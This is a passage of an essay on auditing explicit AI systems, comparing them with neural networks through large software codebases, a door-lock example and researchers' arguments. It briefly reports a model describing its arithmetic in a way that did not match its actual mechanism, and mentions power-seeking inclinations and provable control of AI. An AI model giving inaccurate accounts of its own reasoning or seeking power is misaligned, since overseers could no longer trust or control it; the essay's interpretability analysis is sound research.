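# What Large Software Codebases Show About Auditing Explicit AI Systems

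## What an explicit system is and what an auditor is asked to say about it

An explicit system consists of discrete statements with defined meanings, such as the source code of a computer program, a set of rules, or a graph in which every node and link has a label. Neural networks, the technology behind current chatbots, consist of a mass of numbers that a training process has adjusted, and nobody has given the individual numbers a meaning. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that an ordinary program does something because a person programmed it to, whereas neural networks are, in a phrase he takes from his colleague Chris Olah, "grown more than they are built".

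Some researchers would like AI whose knowledge is written as rules, graphs or programs. People could read that knowledge before relying on it, and so could an auditor, meaning any person or machine whose job is to examine a system and say whether it will behave acceptably. Conventional software allows a test of that hope, because anyone with access to a codebase (all the source code of one program or family of programs) can already read every line of it. Yet errors remain in large codebases for decades, and the programs behave in ways their makers did not foresee.

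### One job, written twice

Suppose a laboratory wants a lock that admits its staff and their visitors. Three rules will do it:

1. A person is cleared if the person is on the staff list.
2. A person is cleared if a cleared person signed them in.
3. The door opens for a person who is cleared and not suspended.

A short function in the programming language Python does the same job:

```
def door_opens(person):
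    if person in suspended:
        return False
    while person not in staff:
        if person not in host:
            return False
        person = host[person]
    return True
```

Here `staff` and `suspended` are lists of names, and `host` is a table that maps each visitor to the person who signed them in. The function rejects a suspended person at once. For anyone else, it looks up the host, then the host's host, and so on. The door opens if it reaches a member of staff and stays shut if it reaches someone without a host.

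The three rules make up a tiny knowledge base, a store of statements and rules from which a separate inference program draws conclusions. The store also needs facts: Ana is on the staff list, Ana signed in Ben, and Ben signed in Cara. In the simplest design, the inference program searches for a rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusion to the store, and repeats until it can add nothing new. Here, rule 1 establishes that Ana is cleared. Rule 2 then establishes that Ben is cleared and, applied again, that Cara is too. The order of the rules doesn't affect the final contents of the store.

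Order matters in a codebase because the machine executes statements in sequence, and each one may change a value that later ones use. If the two lines about suspension were moved unchanged from the top of the function to just above the last line, they would check the wrong person, because by then `person` refers to the member of staff at the top of the chain, not the visitor at the door.

### Inspecting, explaining, predicting

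An auditor may have to do three different things with these few lines. Inspecting means describing the content of an element, explaining means saying why the system did something, and predicting means saying what it will do in unseen cases.

The door is easy to inspect. Anyone who reads English can say what rule 3 requires, and a beginner in Python can say what any line of the function does.

Explaining is nearly as easy. Suppose the door opened for Cara at nine on Tuesday. She was not on the suspended list, her host was Ben, his host was Ana, and Ana was on the staff list. That explanation is complete if the auditor knows what the lists contained at that time, which the program's text alone does not show. In the recorded conversation *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson, who studies the insides of language models at Anthropic, points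 out that a person can step through the lines of ordinary software and see which one was responsible. He distinguishes explanations that are correct about the mechanism from those that merely make sense to the listener, such as a commentator's remark that a tennis player missed because she was distracted. For example, when asked how it had added two numbers, one of Anthropic's models described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to. The researchers found that it had run several paths in parallel, some estimating the rough size of the sum and one working out the last digit. The door program's trace is the sequence of steps that opened the door, so an explanation that follows the trace cannot differ from the mechanism in this way.

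Predicting the system's behavior goes less well. The laboratory suspends Ana on Wednesday. The door still opens for Cara, because rule 3 checks only whether the person at the door is suspended. Ana stays on the staff list, so Ben and Cara stay cleared. Presumably the laboratory did not want to admit a suspended employee's guests, or their guests. Then on Friday Cara, by now a regular, signs Ben in for the following week, and her name replaces Ana's as his host. Ben's host is now Cara and Cara's host is Ben, so the function loops forever and the door never responds. Given the same facts, the rules lead to a refusal, because nothing in them makes either visitor cleared. The two versions had agreed on every case anybody had tried, but they behave differently in this untested one.

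The example shows that prediction is a separate step from reading the lines, because the reader has to think of cases that no line mentions (a suspended host, a circle of hosts). A careful reader could have spotted both problems in a few minutes, so the example doesn't show how hard prediction is in general.

The tasks also do not form a strict hierarchy. A guard who has watched the door for a year can predict what it will do on ordinary days without having seen any of the program. Batson's comparison is willow bark, which people took for headaches before anyone knew about its active compound. This kind of knowledge becomes unreliable in new situations, which is why Batson wants to understand the mechanism.

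Amodei makes a related argument that people do not understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, and so cannot meaningfully predict whether the networks will take harmful actions that nobody intended. He may well be right, but it does not follow that somebody who understands every mechanism in a system can predict what the whole will do, which is what the hope for explicit systems requires. One of his footnotes contains a counterexample. He lists cellular automata among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, yet these are as explicit as a system can be, since they are grids of cells that all follow one written rule, often a very short one.

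### Defects, and how people look for them

To judge whether it was an error for the door to open for Cara after Ana's suspension, an auditor needs a specification, a statement of what a system is supposed to do that is separate from the system itself. The rules cannot settle the question, since the door did what they require. If the laboratory had written down that visitors may enter only while a member of staff in good standing answers for them, opening the door would plainly have violated that specification.

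A defect, which programmers usually call a bug, is an error in the written system that can make it behave wrongly. A latent defect is one that nobody has noticed yet, as the endless circle was from the day the lock went in until that Friday. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker could use. The circle was one, because two visitors who knew about it could jam the lock whenever they liked.

Programmers look for such things in several ways. In code review, someone other than the author reads a change, usually before the project accepts it. According to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, Google expects all its code to be reviewed, and a change often needs both a detailed reading by one developer and the approval of an owner of that part of the codebase. Static analysis examines code automatically without running it. A static analysis tool might flag the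 door function because nothing guarantees that its loop ends. At Google, reviewers see such findings in the same tool they use to read the change.

Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Random visitor tables would soon include a circle, and the function would hang. Older fuzzers generated their inputs blindly. American Fuzzy Lop, which Michal Zalewski released in 2014, records which paths through the program each input triggers, keeps any input that triggers a new path, and alters the kept inputs to make more. The developers of SQLite, a small database engine, had concentrated for years on a demanding test standard that requires exercising every branch in the core code. Fuzzers still found many problems, including a few cases in which the engine computed wrong results. The developers, who could read every line of the program, write that American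 Fuzzy Lop can discover "behaviors that were never envisioned by the designers".

### How long a million lines is

Programmers measure the size of code in lines, often excluding blank lines and comments, or in thousands of lines (KLOC). Defect density, the usual measure of code quality, is the number of known defects per unit of size, usually KLOC.

A million lines is as long as fourteen copies of *War and Peace*, by the estimate of Ganssle (2008), in *A Million Lines of Code*. Code reads more slowly than Tolstoy, too. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246 of them, from a method in which individual programmers check their own work. They found that reading at 200 lines an hour or slower caught more than half of the defects in the code. At that pace a million lines takes 5,000 hours, or about two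 and a half years of full-time reading, and a good share of the defects would still be there at the end. (The figure is a rough guide at best, since a stranger to a large codebase faces a harder job than an author rereading a program.)

A million lines of code is not much for well-known software. SQLite is one of the small ones, with about 156,000 lines in its May 2023 version, plus 590 times as much test code. CPython, the standard program for running Python, grew from a few lines in 1990 to 2.9 million in 2026, according to *CPython* (Ulbrych, 2026). Microsoft's Windows NT operating system had reached 29 million lines by around 2000, according to a Microsoft developer's presentation reported in Joel on Software's *And You Thought You Had Source Control Problems* (2001). An undated Open Hub count puts the Firefox browser at 32.7 million.

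The measured size of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, depends on what one counts. *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (Linux Pro Magazine, 2026) attributes its figure to a counting tool called cloc. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, sk ran cloc and three other tools on the first test version of that release. Cloc counted only 40.4 million lines, because by default it skips a type of file that describes hardware. The 43.2 million figure is a raw count of every line in every file, and about 32.4 million of those lines are code. Support for AMD's graphics chips accounts for about 6.35 million lines, some of them in automatically generated tables. Most computers also never load most of the kernel, since the bulk of it supports hardware they don't have. An auditor of a single machine therefore has less to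 read than the total suggests, once they have worked out which parts the machine uses.

Google's shared codebase is far larger than any of these, at about two billion lines in January 2015. In 2014 the company's developers and automated systems changed roughly 15 million lines of it every week. Google's engineers estimated at the time that the entire Linux kernel was about that size.

### Why software is the baseline

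Software suits the test because it is fully explicit. Some of these codebases are also more than thirty years old, so their defects have had time to surface. Researchers have spent decades counting those defects and observing how programmers read code.

Software is also written by people trying to make themselves understood. Nearly five million lines of the Linux kernel are comments, which exist only for human readers. Google's reviewers comment on the choice of names and the quality of the comments, as well as on whether the code works. Amodei remarks that neural networks, by contrast, are "not optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans". Software is therefore a favourable case for explicitness. If code that people wrote for other people to read still surprises them, there is little reason to expect fewer surprises from rules or programs that a machine has produced without that care.

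The comparison with software is imperfect. Programmers work to deadlines and focus on features, so a system designed for auditing from the start might do better. Programs also consist mostly of instructions, whereas a knowledge base such as Cyc, a very large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, contains claims about the world that can be false.

There are three views on what explicitness guarantees about predicting a complex system, leaving aside what testing, proof and long use add. The first is that explicitness gives an auditor most of what the job needs, since people can read the system, trace any behaviour to its cause and correct the line responsible. The second is that past some size, nobody can keep enough of the statements in mind to foresee what they do together, however clear each one is. The third is that human reading does not matter, and explicitness is important because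 a machine can prove things about statements with defined meanings.

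## The view that an explicit system can be read, traced and corrected

People who think that explicitness gives an auditor most of what the job needs rely on four separate claims:

1. Each element of the system has a declared meaning.
2. Anyone can trace an output back, step by step, to whatever produced it.
3. A person who finds an error can correct it in the one place where it sits.
4. The structure limits what the system can do, so the auditor has less to check.

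A person can accept some of these and reject others, and the people who defend explicit systems lean on different ones.

### Meanings that come with the system

The auditor of the laboratory's door knows that `host` is a table of who signed in whom, because the programmer set it up as one, but the auditor of a neural network has no list of what its parts represent. Amodei describes how Anthropic's researchers tried to find out. A few single neurons stood for a recognisable concept, but most responded to an incoherent mix of many, so the researchers searched for combinations of neurons that each fit one concept. They found more than 30 million of these in a medium-sized model and used another AI system to label them. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

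Python defines what `person in suspended` does, but it doesn't ensure that the list matches the people the laboratory has suspended. John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) makes this point about labels, and it drew replies from researchers who work on explicit systems. One of them, Tan Zhi Xuan, works on probabilistic programming, which means writing models as programs that handle uncertainty. In *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, Xuan distinguishes between structural readability, which lets a reader see what the parts are and how they fit together, and the readability of names, which depends on whether they tell the reader anything. If someone replaced every name in the door function with a random string, a programmer could still see that the function follows a chain of links until it reaches a member of some list.

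Xuan expects machine-written programs to have a readable structure, because people design the building blocks from which the machine chooses. One system writes programs that describe a series of measurements, and a reader can tell from the program whether the series probably repeats, follows a straight trend or changes character at some point. Researchers already use language models to make deliberately scrambled code readable again, and Xuan thinks the same techniques will work for naming the parts of machine-written code.

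In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis wants a machine to write a model of the world good enough to yield, for instance, a full method for understanding neural networks. He wants people to be able to read the model, though he says this may be as hard as the tasks "understand a vast complex codebase" and "learn new physics from a textbook" combined. He also wants it arranged top-down, so that someone who has learned the layout can quickly find a particular piece of information.

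Ruthenis thinks this is possible because of how people understand complex things. They can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies, bodies and large programs by breaking them into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. He infers that the world itself divides up in this way. A process that searched for the shortest exact description of a huge body of data would then find the same divisions, because stating shared information once takes less space than repeating it.

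To keep the result readable, he would measure the description's length in a language people know, such as Python. The process might produce better concepts, but it would have to define them in that language first, and he expects the shortest definitions to be chains of simple steps. A neural network would lengthen the description, which would have to include every one of its numbers. An auditor could pick any part of the finished model, follow its definitions back to familiar terms, and then work forwards again.

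Nobody has built such a system, and Ruthenis calls one of his three subproblems "basically greenfield". He also expects some messiness, including code-golfing, which means making a program as short as possible, usually at the expense of readability. This problem seems more serious than he allows, because his process directly rewards shortness. Even if everything works, he describes the result as comparable to a vast codebase plus some unfamiliar physics, so it can hardly be easier to audit than a vast codebase.

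### Following an output back

Batson's remark that a person can step through the lines is close to literally true of ordinary software, since programmers have debuggers for this. Frazier and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers had to invent tools to trace how a language model wrote a single couplet. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model ended the second with "a starving rabbit". Batson had expected it to choose its words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end, but the researchers found that it was already considering "rabbit" before the second line began. When they suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

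Douglas Lenat, who founded the Cyc project, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, argue in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that a trustworthy system should be able to recount the reasoning behind any answer. Someone who keeps asking "why?" should reach more and more basic reasons, and finally facts whose source is on record. Cyc can do this because it reaches a conclusion by chaining together written statements. The chain from Cara through Ben and Ana to the staff list is a small example.

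The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reaches a similar conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), which criticizes the practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. She points out that such an explanation must sometimes disagree with the model it explains, since otherwise nobody would need the original. She would rather use a model that people can read in the first place. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. On data from Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A judge can hold three rules in mind at once, so the example is strong evidence about small models but only weak evidence about a system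 with a million lines of code.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, a man who describes himself as a program synthesis researcher (someone who works on getting machines to write programs) offered a method that approximates a neural network with a decision tree. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each answer determining the next question, until it reaches an output. Another reader objected that a tree big enough to imitate GPT-3 would be very hard to predict in new circumstances, even though anyone could trace a given decision through it. The researcher replied, in *All of Darmani's Comments + Replies*, that being able to trace back through the tree "counts as victory, at least in comparison to neural nets", and that the same criticism applies to any large software system.

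He is right that tracing scales much better than reading. A tree thirty questions deep can contain about a billion questions, and nobody will read them all, but the trace of any one decision is thirty questions long. Other explicit systems can have much longer traces. A program that repeats a short loop a billion times has a trace a billion steps long, and the person explaining its output has to find the few steps that matter. Rudin's objection also applies to his example. A trace explains what the tree did, and it explains the neural network only where the two happen to agree, unless the tree replaces the network.

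The commenter, who posts as Darmani, is almost certainly James Koppel. *Advanced Software Design*, a CoRecursive podcast interview, introduces Koppel as a doctoral student in program synthesis at MIT. Darmani's profile on the forum Hacker News links to Koppel's website and describes a company he has since co-founded. The company's premise is that AI has made people ten times faster at writing code while their ability to understand code "remains as slow as ever". This is compatible with the comment, because a person can trace one output without understanding the rest of the program.

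### Simulators that nobody understands whole

Xuan's best argument cites three large programs. The Unity game engine contains a model of the physical world that game makers can configure, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates the spread of disease across whole societies. Xuan concedes that such programs may be "too complex for any single individual to understand", yet claims that they are far more interpretable and useful than learned neural models. The programs are plainly useful, so if they are also interpretable, they contradict a rough law proposed by another commenter, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful.

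Large codebases are interpretable in the sense that people can divide the work of reading them. Someone who wants to know how RenderMan treats a glossy surface can read that part of the code and ignore the part that opens files, and a colleague can do the reverse. No one has to read all of it. Engineers manage most large machines this way, and requiring one person to understand the whole system would rule out airliners too.

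However, a large explicit system can be open to inspection and still surprise its makers. Epidemic modellers, for example, run a simulator because they cannot work out from its rules, which they wrote themselves, how many people will be ill in March. Unforeseen results are useful in a simulator, but unforeseen behaviour is what an auditor worries about in a system that acts.

Xuan says that program synthesis is "only in its infancy" at writing such models, and thinks that readability may reduce performance in some areas, such as recognising low-level visual patterns. In the longer term, Xuan hopes for world models that people can "understand, verify, and edit", and calls this a minority view among people who work on AI alignment.

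### Correcting an error where it sits

The door example shows why editing an explicit system is attractive. To stop a suspended employee's guests from getting in, the laboratory only has to change rule 2 to read "a cleared person who is not suspended signed them in". In the Python version, the programmer adds two lines inside the loop to refuse entry if the host just looked up is on the suspended list. These lines must go directly after the line that looks up the host. If they went one line higher, they would check Cara and Ben but never Ana, because the loop ends as soon as it reaches a member of staff. The correction is confined to one place, but whoever makes it has to understand the surrounding code.

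ProbComp (2026), a project that builds AI from probabilistic programs, claims that people can design, debug and test such programs module by module, in contrast to neural networks. But its code is partly learned from data and partly generated from ordinary language, so the person debugging it may be the first to read it. Neural networks do allow some editing. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of their model, it began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. That adjustment was deliberately crude, and a more careful one might affect unrelated conversations less.

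How far a correction's effects reach matters more than how many lines it changes. Ruthenis's ideal model would store each piece of information in only one place, so an error would need fixing only there. But the fix would immediately change everything that relied on the faulty definition, including parts that had come to depend on the error. Programmers face the same tradeoff when they move repeated code into one shared function.

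### Limits that leave less to check

Amodei writes that training could give AI systems an inclination to seek power "in a way that ordinary deterministic software never will". He also reports that some financial and safety-critical businesses avoid neural networks because nobody can fully set the limits of their behaviour. If those limits can be set for explicit systems, an auditor can rule out whole classes of behaviour without testing for them.

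A Bayesian network shows how this might work. It is a graph whose nodes are quantities, such as rain and the wetness of a pavement, and whose arrows show which ones influence which. The program that uses it only calculates how probable some quantities are given the others, so an auditor who trusts that program has only the graph left to check. Rudin wants models with similar restrictions. For example, a lender could use a model whose form guarantees that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, so auditors would not have to look for cases where it does.

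However, restricting the building blocks does not by itself restrict the behaviour. Xuan notes in passing that neural networks are also programs and use a narrower set of operations than ordinary code, yet nobody finds them easier to audit as a result. The lender's rule is useful because it limits the output itself. Ruthenis hopes for a similar limit in proposing a model of the world without goals, though he grants that anything so strongly optimised is inherently dangerous and fairly difficult to make safe.

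### Which audit task each claim serves

Declared meanings help an auditor inspect a system. This claim would be in doubt if competent readers often misunderstood what a line of code does, if reviewers regularly missed defects in the lines they were reading, or if names and comments in old code often described something the code no longer did.

Engineers trace a system to explain what it did. Failures would count against the claim that explicit systems can be traced if engineers had the source code and good records of what happened but could not find the cause, or found it too late to be useful. Failures that nobody foresaw do not count against it if someone could explain them afterwards.

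Correcting a system starts with an explanation of what went wrong, but judging whether the correction is safe requires predicting what the changed system will do. For software, the relevant measure is the share of repairs that fail or introduce a new defect. If programmers mostly repair code safely in systems that none of them fully understands, that gives considerable support to the view that an explicit system can be read, traced and corrected.

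Only the claim about limits, of the four, bears directly on prediction, since it concerns what a system will never do. One well-documented case of a system doing something its structure supposedly ruled out would refute the claim for that system. The door function comes close to being such a case. It appears to have two possible results, open or shut, but once Ben and Cara are recorded as each other's hosts, it produces neither for them.

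Xuan and Darmani both defend explicit systems by comparing them with neural networks, so bugs in conventional software, however many, would not refute their arguments. But an auditor who has to approve or reject a system needs more than a favorable comparison, because a system can be much easier to understand than a neural network and still be too hard to understand for the auditor to vouch for it.

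## The view that size defeats explicitness

Wentworth disputes even the favourable comparison with neural networks in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He starts from a small causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of cause and effect. The season influences how much it rains and how often people run their sprinklers. Rain and sprinklers both wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery:

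```
season -> rain      -> wet pavement -> slippery pavement
season -> sprinkler -> wet pavement
```

With probabilities attached, this is a Bayesian network, and the English words play no part in what a program calculates from it. Wentworth notes that the same code could describe his sleep: the season influences his room's temperature and how much he exercises, both influence how well he sleeps, and his sleep influences how much he gets done the next day. He could also replace the words with random strings:

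```
k7q -> w2d -> x9f -> m4t
k7q -> b8r -> x9f
```

The program would still calculate the same probabilities, so the model's content is unchanged, but it looks much less readable. Wentworth concludes that most of the original's readability came from the labels. A reader who finds the original diagram clear is trusting that the value of the node called `rain` goes up and down with the rain. This correspondence between a symbol and the thing it stands for is called grounding.

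Wentworth concedes that nobody designed causal diagrams to supply their own grounding, but he thinks grounding is what interpretability is about. Someone who studies a neural network might hope to find a neuron that responds reliably to trees. The matching task for an explicit model is to ignore the name of the node called `tree` and check whether the node really tracks trees. Wentworth thinks we are no better at one task than the other. He suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because they have no labels to mislead us.

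### Where the labels come from

One commenter replied that the variables have labels because the data had them. If the figures for `rain` came from a rain gauge, that is a fact about the model, and crossing out the name removes the information about which process is being modeled. Another pointed out that labels in older systems usually have simple origins. The season comes from a calendar and the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on its valve, so an auditor who doubts the label can check the valve.

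This reply works well for quantities that somebody has measured, including everything in the sprinkler diagram. It doesn't help with nodes that a learning process created to fit the data, and those nodes would probably make up most of a large learned model.

Even measured quantities need careful definition. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a post on language model research, argues that the mathematics of causal diagrams assumes well-defined variables and can neither supply nor validate them. For example, "does obesity cause death?" is not a definite question until someone says how a person's weight would change, and over what period. The post's model of good practice is John Snow, who went door to door during the 1854 cholera outbreak to find out which company supplied each household's water. For language models, it proposes that people check by hand whether a variable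 means what its description claims, and that anyone who disagrees can audit a hundred samples. This is feasible for five variables, but auditing a billion this way would take a hundred billion judgments.

Programmers have, in effect, been running Wentworth's relabelling experiment for decades, because a compiler usually discards the names they chose for variables when it translates a program into machine instructions. According to an essay in Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of language models, a line such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. But the essay also argues that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program uses it, and that people often do come to understand even a compiled operating system. For example, if a program adds one to a number after every wrong password and locks the account when the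 number reaches five, the number counts wrong passwords, whatever its name.

So Wentworth overstates the case if he means that all the readability came from the labels. The meanings can be recovered without them, but this is slow and requires knowing what some of the inputs and outputs are. These replies succeed for an auditor who wants to inspect one element, but they don't make it practical to check the grounding of every element in a very large system.

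### Names that drift

In the comments, Wentworth extended his argument to ordinary software, which he admitted "sounds a bit troll-y" but thought was basically true. He argued that in large programs written by people, too, variables diverge in practice from what they supposedly represent, which makes the programs uninterpretable. He thinks plenty of common bugs are examples of this divergence.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the laboratory rents out a bench to a small company. The tenants need to come and go without a host, so a programmer adds their names to `staff`, and the door works as everybody wanted. A year later, another programmer has to restrict access to a directory of employees' home addresses:

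```
def may_open_directory(person):
    return person in staff and person not in suspended
```

The tenants can now look up where everyone lives. A reviewer who read only the new function would find nothing wrong with it. The older change was also harmless until somebody relied on the name `staff`, which by then meant "people who may enter without a host". Nothing in the code recorded this new meaning.

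David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, describes the same process in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He writes that programmers begin with simple rules about what their data mean. The rules become more complicated as programmers find new uses for existing variables, and eventually somebody makes an error. Because there is so much to remember, correcting old problems often creates new ones. In the laboratory's case, the programmer can easily split `staff` into two lists, but then has to decide which list each use of the name was meant to refer to. That takes a minute with two uses and much longer with several hundred, some of them written by people who have left.

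Drift also weakens explanations. The trace of how a tenant opened the directory ends with "she is on the staff list". The program did find her on that list, but she is not a member of staff. An auditor would have to know the company, and not just its code, to notice the discrepancy.

Another commenter objected that such human mistakes seem easier to fix than the results of a completely opaque labelling process. Wentworth had already granted that, at a given size, the problem is much worse in machine-generated systems. When asked how he could still say that neural networks are no less interpretable, he answered that a fair comparison needs an explicit system that does the same job as the network, and that nobody could write one by hand. This answer saves his claim about AI, but it also means that ordinary codebases are a milder case than the systems he is worried about.

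### Five elements or a trillion

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, agreed with the point of Wentworth's post but thought the title too strong. If a neural network needs 5,000 unlabelled numbers to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs only 5, the program is obviously more interpretable. But if the network needs a quadrillion and the program a trillion, presumably neither is interpretable, and calling the program "more interpretable" may be literally true but is misleading.

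The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, so the comparison depends on whether a person can work through the smaller number. At one element per second, a person gets through 5 elements in five seconds, 5,000 in under an hour and a half, and a trillion in about 32,000 years. Byrnes suggested that a better title would have been "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too". He distinguishes today's typical probabilistic programs, which have a handful of parameters that people understand, from the billions of unlabelled nodes and connections he expects if anyone scales them up to general intelligence.

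Most large codebases fall between his two cases. A million-line program is too long for one person to keep in mind, but a team can read it in a few months, so his numbers don't show whether such a program is interpretable.

Other commenters defended explicit systems without denying that they can be huge. One argued that if researchers looked inside a neural network and found it running a known procedure for probabilistic inference on an enormous graph, that would be great progress even if the graph itself remained mysterious. People who build the system as a graph already know this much about it. Wentworth called this a decent argument and said he at least partly accepted it.

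The argument works well for explaining an output, because the auditor knows what kind of process produced it and can ask which observations raised the probability and by how much. It works less well for predicting what the system will conclude in a new case, because that depends on the graph, the one part left to check and the part nobody understands.

Another reply was that learned explicit models and neural networks differ in degree, but that the difference could matter because it might let people build larger systems before something goes badly wrong. Wentworth agreed with this as a quantitative claim. The commenter who made it was not sure the difference is large, and another guessed it is tiny. The second commenter imagined turning a neural network into a graph of a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. If people needed 1,000 units of understanding before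 it was safe to use big models for critical decisions, he thought the graph would provide between 1 and 5. These figures are only a guess, but his objection doesn't depend on the relabelling argument, because he assumed the explicit system was perfectly grounded and still found its size overwhelming.

### Stepping through the whole model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks that human limits leave only a few orders of magnitude to argue about. People might disagree about whether 50 rules or 5,000 are too many, but nobody could step through a million in reasonable time.

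Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a small neural network. Good, Kovach and colleagues write in *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* that decision trees lack their famous readability in practice, because realistic data produce deep trees and people combine many trees to improve results. They have a reason to stress this problem, since they are introducing a method meant to help with it, but the problem is a familiar one.

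A decision tree at least keeps the trace of each decision short, but a long list of rules may not. Suppose a lender works down a list of 400 rules and applies the first one that fits. Rule 300 approves anyone who has held the same job for five years, but some of these people may still be refused, because the rule reaches only applicants to whom none of the first 299 rules applied. An auditor therefore has to know those 299 rules to say what rule 300 does in practice. The trace of a decision made by rule 300 is also long, since it has to show why each earlier rule didn't apply. Rudin's list for predicting new arrests avoids these problems because it has only three rules.

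The number attached to a well-labelled element can also depend on the rest of the model. Lipton's example is a formula that adds up weighted factors to estimate a person's risk of flu. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. The label is accurate in both versions, but a reader who looked only at that weight could draw opposite conclusions about vaccines from the two.

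Stepping through a model shows its output only for the inputs a person chooses. The door function passes Lipton's test easily, but someone could step through it for every visitor in the first week without thinking of a circle of hosts. Being simulatable is not enough for prediction, but it helps, because a person who can hold the whole model in mind can look for the awkward cases. One of Wentworth's commenters described a tree detector that relies on green pixels. Anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth replied that he would not call the detector interpretable, since it doesn't track trees, but it would still be useful to an auditor who wants to predict its mistakes.

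### Why software is not like a bridge

Parnas had a more basic reason to doubt that people can predict what large programs will do. In 1985, he resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, because he believed nobody could build trustworthy software for it. One of the essays he submitted with his resignation explains why software in general is less reliable than the products of older engineering fields.

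Traditional engineering deals mostly with continuous systems, in which a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. If a bridge bends a little under 20 tonnes and slightly more under 30, an engineer can be confident about 25, as long as the materials stay within their normal range. A few tests therefore cover many untested cases.

Software moves between discrete states, and neighbouring states need not produce similar results. In the door program, one changed entry in the table of hosts jammed the door. Exhaustive testing works for discrete systems with few states, but even the door's eight-line function has too many. With ten employees and ten visitors, each visitor can have no host or any of the other nineteen people, which makes about ten trillion possible tables. Checking a million tables a second would take almost four months.

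Computer hardware also has a vast number of states. Parnas explains that engineers can cope because they build it from many copies of very small circuits that they can test exhaustively. He adds that the design errors they do find are usually in the parts that don't repeat. Software seldom has this kind of repetition, because a programmer who needs the same operation in a thousand places writes it once and refers to it each time.

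The usual remedy is to divide a program into modules, small parts that programmers can analyse separately. Parnas was a leading advocate of this and thinks it clearly helps. But he says surprises remain even in well-organised systems, because people cannot fully understand all the conditions that arise when the parts interact.

The problem is smaller than the number of states suggests. A careful reader doesn't need to check ten trillion tables one by one, because they fall into a few kinds: a visitor's chain of hosts leads to an employee, stops short, or goes round in a circle. Parnas accepts that people can analyse a small component completely in this way, so his argument depends on how the number of kinds grows when components interact. He supports that part with experience but no measurements.

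He also makes continuity sound safer than it is. He writes that continuous systems can contain "no hidden surprises", but the image classifiers that Lipton discusses compute continuous scores, and researchers have made them misclassify pictures through changes that people cannot see. The bridge avoids such surprises because its response is gradual as well as continuous. Some explicit models also respond gradually, such as a lender's formula that adds up a few weighted factors, and a handful of tests on these models does support conclusions about the cases in between.

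In 1985, Parnas trusted rule-based programs, the explicit AI of the time, even less than badly organised conventional ones. Researchers built the rule-based programs by asking experts for their rules of thumb, then adding a new rule whenever they found a case the old ones didn't handle. He thought the resulting behaviour was usually "poorly understood and hard to predict". He had also recently read that a widely praised program for configuring VAX computers had become a nightmare to maintain.

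Some of his arguments against missile defence had little to do with size. He said that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions, and that nobody would have time to repair it during a war. He says ordinary software becomes dependable through trial and error, and companies release it once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in a draft *Statement on SDI* that some opponents of the plan implied that principles of computer science showed the programs to be impossible. He suspected them of wishful thinking. McCarthy was right that a lack of continuity does not prove the programs impossible. But it does mean that an auditor cannot infer behaviour in untested cases from tested ones in the way that a bridge engineer can, even with accurate labels and a known inference procedure.

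Parnas knew of one possible substitute for the engineer's mathematics. Logic can handle discontinuous functions, but he thought it was far from ready. The correctness proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, and the mathematical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program itself.

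## The view that explicitness matters because machines can prove things about it

Some researchers now think that logic, which Parnas judged unready in 1985, can handle large programs or soon will. They accept that nobody can keep a million lines in mind, but they don't think anyone needs to. Klein writes in *Correct OS kernel?* that "programs are just mathematics in the end". On this view, statements with defined meanings are valuable because a computer can check what must follow from them in every case, including cases nobody has thought of.

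Formal verification is machine-checked proof that code meets a specification under stated assumptions. If it works on large systems, it helps with prediction, the audit task where reading the code helps least.

### Asking an AI for a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro apply the idea to AI. They want people to build powerful AI systems that provably meet requirements people have set, and argue that this is the only way to guarantee control. The AI could stay as opaque as today's neural networks, as long as it had to supply a proof that each action it recommended was safe, because no AI, however intelligent, could prove something false.

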